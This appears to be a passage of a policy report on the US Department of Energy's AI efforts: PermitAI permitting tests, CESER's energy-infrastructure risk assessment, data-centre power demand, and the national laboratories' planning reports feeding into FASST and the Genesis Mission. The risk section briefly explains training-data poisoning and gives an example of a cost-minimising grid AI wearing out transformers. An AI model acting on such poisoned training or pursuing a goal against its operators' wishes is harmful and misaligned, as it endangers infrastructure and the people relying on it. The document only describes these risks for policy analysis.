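The drafting test was a joint project with OpenAI. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes 102 test cases that 19 experts built from impact statements published by 19 agencies. The researchers gave the cases to coding agents, AI systems that can split a task into steps, search documents and revise their own drafts. The experts found that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, said the systems "still require human oversight". Because the statements were already public, the agents' underlying models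 may have been trained on some of them, which would make the test easier than a new review.

A 15% saving in drafting time would shorten a whole review by less than 15%, because agencies also survey sites, consult other bodies and wait for comments. Most energy projects don't need a long document. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka 2026), which uses a dataset from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), found that 91% of about 31,500 energy-related federal actions received only a categorical exclusion. Larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to face a fuller review, so drafting tools could still matter for the projects that add the most capacity. PNNL has since added help with categorical exclusions, where the saving per case is likely to be small but the number of cases is very large.

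Using AI to sort public comments carries the clearest legal risk. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) warns that agencies could face lawsuits and lose public trust if AI misconstrues or ignores people's concerns. Agencies are still under pressure to use AI for this because the number of comments is rising and some are now written with generative AI.

### Risks, and CESER's assessment of the same day

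CESER, DOE's office for energy security and cybersecurity, published its own report on 29 April 2024. It summarised an interim version of the risk assessment that section 4.3(a)(i) of the order required. CESER prepared it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and companies in the energy sector. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), it covers ten broad sets of uses and four kinds of risk:

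- unintentional failures, such as a demand forecast that goes wrong in record cold because its training data contained only mild winters
- attacks on AI systems, including "poisoning", in which an attacker alters training data so that a model learns the wrong behaviour
- hostile uses of AI, for example to find weaknesses in a utility's network
- compromise of the software supply chain, such as a supplier's program that arrives with malicious code in it.

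The grid report also has four categories of risk, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its operators want. For instance, a system instructed to minimise the cost of power might run transformers so hot that they wear out early. CESER's scheme would treat this as an unintentional failure. The other three categories in that scheme all involve an attacker. Utility Dive covered the two reports together and devoted much of its coverage to the danger of poisoning.

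Accidental failures deserve as much attention as attacks. For example, an operator who relies on a surrogate model's wrong estimate could overload a line even if no one has tampered with the system. Checking the model's suggestions with conventional software and leaving the final decision to a person would catch many such errors. But both checks take time, and speed is much of the model's appeal.

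CESER promised listening sessions with the energy sector in the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published the update. The next yearly assessment would have been due about a week after the order was revoked.

CESER continued its work on the subject under another name, AI-FORTS. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes this programme, which defends energy systems against attackers who use AI, uses AI to improve security, and protects the sector's own AI systems. The description covers many of the same topics as the 2024 assessment but includes little about accidental failure. It cites Trump's AI Action Plan and his Genesis Mission, and does not mention the assessment.

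### Electricity for data centres

The grid report's figure for data centres, up to 3% of US electricity, was too low when it came out. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used about 4.4% in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Its 2026 update, the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, gives a main estimate of 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

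The utilities' research institute EPRI reached a similar range. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects 9% to 17% by 2030, starting from the data centres that are operating, under construction or announced in each state, whereas Berkeley's researchers work from planned shipments of computer equipment. Both methods depend partly on plans that companies could still cancel, but even the lowest figure is about three times the grid report's.

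Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The agency expected their share to reach about 3% by 2030, or around 950 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all the electricity Japan uses today. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%. The power needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, but more people are using AI, and some newer uses take much more energy.

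IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reported that they should account for more than 40% over the next five years. With that much new demand, the grid needs more clean capacity to reach 100% clean electricity. EPRI expects natural gas to provide most of the additional supply under the policies in its reference case. AI could therefore help operators run a cleaner grid while its own demand keeps gas plants open. The grid report seldom quantifies the savings, so its estimates don't show which effect is larger.

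### The advisory board, and what outlived the clean-energy goal

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), a group of outside advisers, considered the problem of power demand in July 2024. SEAB (2025) recommended technical support for data centre owners willing to make long-term financial commitments to newer technologies, including nuclear, geothermal and long-duration energy storage. This was meant to use the companies' need for power to help pay for plants that utilities might consider too risky.

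In December the board turned to the grid report's subject, using AI to deploy clean energy faster. Its working group interviewed experts on the grid, permitting and AI. According to the Department of Energy, the group concluded that AI appeared to have "far reaching potential" to speed up deployment while improving reliability, and that the department could help identify and develop useful tools. The group considered how to speed up existing procedures but not whether to change them. This leaves out some large possible gains, since repealing an unnecessary step saves more time than automating it. The conclusion also rests mainly on expert opinion, so it supports the grid report but doesn't provide the missing measurements. The board had little time to press its advice because Trump took office six weeks later. The department now keeps these reports in an archive of recommendations to former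 secretaries.

The Trump administration dropped the goal of clean electricity by 2035 but kept the permitting pilot. The Department of Energy's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025) presents the pilot as a way to "unleash American energy". Four other federal bodies had joined by then, including the Interior Department and the Army Corps of Engineers, and the AI Action Plan that month promoted testing it across agencies. The software needed little change, because a tool that searches old environmental reviews works as well for a gas pipeline as for a wind farm. DOE aimed to finish the tools in 2026 and release a third version of the dataset by the end of 2025, but Zapatka was still using the second version in August 2026. PNNL plans to add permitting records on geothermal energy and critical minerals, and is looking for commercial partners or more funding to develop the tools further.

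Dynamic line ratings, surrogate models and better forecasts do not depend on the climate goal, since they can help the grid take more power from any source. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, a later analysis from a Washington think tank, cites rising demand, cost and reliability, as well as emissions, as reasons to use AI on the grid. It recommends starting with uses that are immediately useful and easy to scale up. The chapter on other sectors has lost more of its purpose, because its proposals were meant to help the whole economy reach net zero.

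## What the order and the report took from the laboratories' planning reports

DOE's national laboratories had been planning for AI since 2019, and four of them contributed to the grid report. Two of the laboratories' planning reports, from 2020 and 2023, cover much of the subject matter of section 5.2(g), and the 2023 report proposes foundation models for science. Neither the order nor the grid report cites either one. The best evidence of their influence is testimony that DOE's deputy secretary submitted to a Senate hearing less than eight weeks before Biden signed the order, which contains sentences from the 2023 report.

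### The 2019 town halls and the 2020 report

From July to October 2019, Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories held four "town halls" on what AI could do for science in the next decade. The meetings led to *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020), cited here under the names of the three associate laboratory directors who chaired them. The report came out in February 2020 (insideHPC, *Argonne publishes AI for Science report*, 2020).

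The report puts attendance at more than 1,000. A Department of Energy advisory committee wrote in September 2020 that over 1,300 scientists from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities had attended.

The organisers hoped the meetings would lead to a large programme. *AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols, Stevens and Yelick, 2019) compares them to a 2007 series that led to DOE's Exascale Computing Project. (An exascale computer can do a billion billion calculations a second.) The planning reports are therefore partly bids for funding, which is a reason for caution about their claims that only DOE can do the work.

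The 2020 report has 16 chapters on subjects from chemistry and fusion to data storage, including one on "smart energy infrastructure". Most of its proposals use AI as a research tool. For example, a model could generate millions of candidates for new materials, and robotic laboratories could make and test the promising ones. Neural networks could also replace slow parts of a simulation. The report predates the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2021.

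### The 2022 workshops and the 2023 report

The laboratories held three more workshops in the summer of 2022, at Tennessee State University, the University of California, Davis, and Bowie State University in Maryland. This time NNSA and DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, guided the series. The three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, joined the original three in leading the workshops, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*.

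Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, set out the results. They describe six uses of AI:

- surrogate models
- foundation models
- designing materials or devices to order
- controlling complex systems such as the grid
- running robotic laboratories
- writing software.

Carter and colleagues wanted foundation models to become "the digital equivalent" of a human expert in a field. A language model learns by predicting missing words, so it can use vast amounts of unlabelled text. A model of materials or fluid flow needs a comparable training task, which researchers would have to invent. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated such models for scientific and national security uses outside text and ordinary images.

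The laboratories proposed building a set of these models from DOE's data and then connecting several of them to conventional simulations. They expected prototypes within three years, the first "digital experts" within ten and widespread use within twenty. They argued that companies would not do this work because companies follow the market and have different data. DOE also had the computers. By late 2023, two of its machines would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

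The proposals for NNSA were especially ambitious. Major refurbishments of nuclear weapons typically ran three and a half years behind their original schedules. Carter and colleagues suggested training a model on all past and current weapons data so that it could take a list of requirements and propose a detailed design for specialists to work from. They also wanted AI to search satellite images, shipping records and other data for signs of secret weapons programmes abroad. Such programmes are rare, so a model would have few examples to learn from.

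For the energy system, they proposed controls that reconfigure the grid after damage, better forecasts of demand, and ways to train models without pooling companies' private data. They cited an estimate that the 2021 winter power cuts cost Texas as much as $130 billion.

### What the 2023 report meant by testing

Carter and colleagues called for "extensive and rigorous evaluation suites", but mainly to find out whether a model's answers are reliable. In one proposal, a surrogate replaces the slowest part of a physics simulation, and software estimates how uncertain each of the surrogate's answers is. If the uncertainty is too high, the system runs the original calculation instead and adds the result to the surrogate's training data.

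Estimating uncertainty often means training or running many versions of a model, so these checks could take up most of the computing power. They could also take too long. In the report's example, an AI system controlling a grid with many home batteries, solar panels and electric cars might not get a reliable answer in time to act on it.

The report says much less about misuse. It warns that foundation models for security and medicine could "spread harm and pose a national threat", and its chapter on the workforce and ethics briefly calls for "guard-rails". One session at the Davis workshop was on "Emerging Threats in the AI Era". But the chapters on foundation models, NNSA and evaluation do not propose testing whether a company's chatbot could help someone build a weapon. This may be because the workshops took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

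### The Senate hearing of September 2023

On 7 September 2023 the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on AI and DOE's role in it. The committee's *Witness List* (2023) includes David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, and Rick Stevens of Argonne, who had helped to lead both planning reports. AIP's *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* reports that the committee's chair, Joe Manchin, already wanted the country to build on DOE's supercomputing work instead of starting duplicate programmes at other agencies.

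Turk (2023), in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, praised the 2023 report by name and repeated several of its sentences almost word for word, including passages on supercomputers and on modernising the grid. Both texts contain the same grammatical mistake, saying that "the introduction of powerful language models" to the public "have revealed" a need to understand them better. According to AIP, Turk told the senators that DOE was proposing a major programme, based in part on the report, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST).

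The report had therefore shaped what DOE's leaders were asking for before Biden signed the order. The hearing does not show whether the officials who drafted the order had read the report.

Both witnesses went further than the report on dangerous models. Turk said NNSA was already working with companies to analyse the outputs of AI models and develop safeguards to stop the models from helping "malevolent actors". He called for red-teaming and listed nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and cyber weapons among the risks.

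Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, warned that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. He said DOE could act as a "trusted neutral party", helping to assess other developers' models, automating as much of the work as possible, and sharing its methods with regulators. Some of this work would have to be done in secure facilities.

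Stevens also argued that DOE should build its own models even though it could buy commercial ones. Commercial systems would never be trained deeply on the laboratories' data, he said, and DOE needed models it could validate and run in classified settings. He still wanted researchers to use commercial systems where they were the best tool. He called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His laboratory stood to gain from such a project, though that does not make his technical arguments wrong.

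### How closely the order matches the 2023 report

The table compares the order's main AI tasks for DOE with the closest proposals in the 2023 report.

| Clause | Closest proposal in the 2023 report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(b): tests for weapons and infrastructure dangers; guardrails | Tests of accuracy and reliability; a brief call for guard-rails | Loose |
| 5.2(g)(ii): tools for building foundation models for science | Foundation models built from DOE's scientific data | Close |
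| 5.2(g)(ii): models to speed up permitting | None in the chapters on foundation models and energy | Absent |
| 5.2(g)(iii): AI tools against climate risks | Climate simulations at least 1,000 times faster; design tools for clean energy | Loose |
| 5.2(g)(iv): partnerships to build foundation models on DOE's computers | Joint work with companies, universities, other agencies and international partners | Close |
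| 5.2(g)(v): office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies | An initiative across all of DOE | Loose |

Even the close matches are weak evidence of borrowing. Section 5.2(g)(iv) calls for foundation models for science, energy and national security, the same three fields named in the title of the laboratories' report. But these are DOE's main missions, so any official writing about the department might have listed them. "Foundation model" was a common term by 2023, and the order also uses a version of the term in its rules for companies.

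Two of the clauses match the hearing more closely than the report. Turk's description of NNSA's work on model outputs and safeguards is very close to section 4.1(b). He also said AI could cut the time for planning and permitting infrastructure "from years to weeks", and DOE's policy office had started its own project on AI for permits that year. The drafters had other sources on safety too, including the promise leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models for biological and cyber risks.

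If *AI for Science, Energy and Security* influenced the order, it most likely did so through DOE. Departments normally comment on the parts of a draft order that affect them, and DOE's leaders were already using the report. Stevens, Carter and colleagues presented it to one of DOE's scientific advisory committees in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Proof of the influence would require a draft of the order or an account from someone who worked on it.

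The grid report has even less connection to the planning reports. It shares ideas with them, such as surrogate models and better forecasts, but engineers were already working on these elsewhere. A single endnote refers to newer work by the laboratories, their then-forthcoming "AI for Energy" report.

### The laboratories' energy report

The laboratories' energy report is the document that most clearly follows from the planning reports. Its full title, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy*, is similar to that of the 2023 report, and Stevens was again one of the lead authors. Others included Claus Daniel, who led Argonne's work on energy technologies, and Kirsten Laurin-Kovitz, who led its work on nuclear technologies and national security. The report came out of a workshop in late 2023 and sets "grand challenges" in five areas: nuclear energy, the power grid, carbon management, energy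 storage and energy materials.

One challenge in nuclear energy is speeding up licensing. A company that wants to build a reactor has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the reactor will be safe, in an application that can run to thousands of pages. AI could find relevant passages in earlier applications, draft routine sections, and check that figures are consistent throughout.

Laurin-Kovitz said in an Argonne National Laboratory release that design, deployment and licensing can account for up to half the time a new technology takes to reach the market. If they took five years out of ten, and AI shortened them by a fifth, the technology would arrive a year earlier. Speeding up licensing alone would save less time. The commission's staff would still have to review the application, and a mistake in an AI-written section could add a delay.

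The two "AI for Energy" reports are easy to confuse. DOE's grid report mostly covers near-term tools, while the laboratories' report has a ten-year horizon and covers nuclear energy and new materials in much more depth. They overlap most on paperwork, since software that searches old environmental reviews could also search old reactor applications.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

FASST was DOE's attempt to turn the planning reports into a programme. In July 2024 the department published its plan for FASST, which had four parts: data prepared for AI, computing, safe and trustworthy models, and applications. Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act that month to authorise $2.4 billion a year for five years.

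The committee returned to the subject in September 2024, when Fu asked for its support. *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use* (Davidson, 2024) reported that senators pressed officials on global competition and AI's strain on the grid. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025. Even if the bill had passed, DOE would have needed a separate appropriation to spend the money.

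The Genesis Mission revived much of the plan. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which directed DOE to build a shared platform for AI research. The platform is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and data with foundation models for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The 2023 report discusses all of these. Like Stevens in 2023, the order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it does not cite the laboratories' reports.

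Carter and colleagues wanted AI to help make the energy system carbon neutral and predict the effects of climate change, and Biden's order asked for tools against climate risks. But Trump's order does not mention climate change. Its priorities include nuclear fission and fusion, which the laboratories had also promoted, along with critical materials, manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors.

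The Genesis order also has no equivalent of section 4.1(b). Its security rules protect the platform's data and models from theft and unauthorised access, but do not require DOE to test whether commercial models could help someone build a weapon. The reliability tests in the 2023 report are still relevant because a scientist using one of the mission's models needs to know when not to trust it.

By late 2026 the mission had a graduate fellowship and a national security role, but its director was still asking Congress for more money. The 2023 report had called for teams of hundreds of people for each major project and at least several more exascale computers. Work on that scale depends on large sums from Congress or from companies willing to share the cost.
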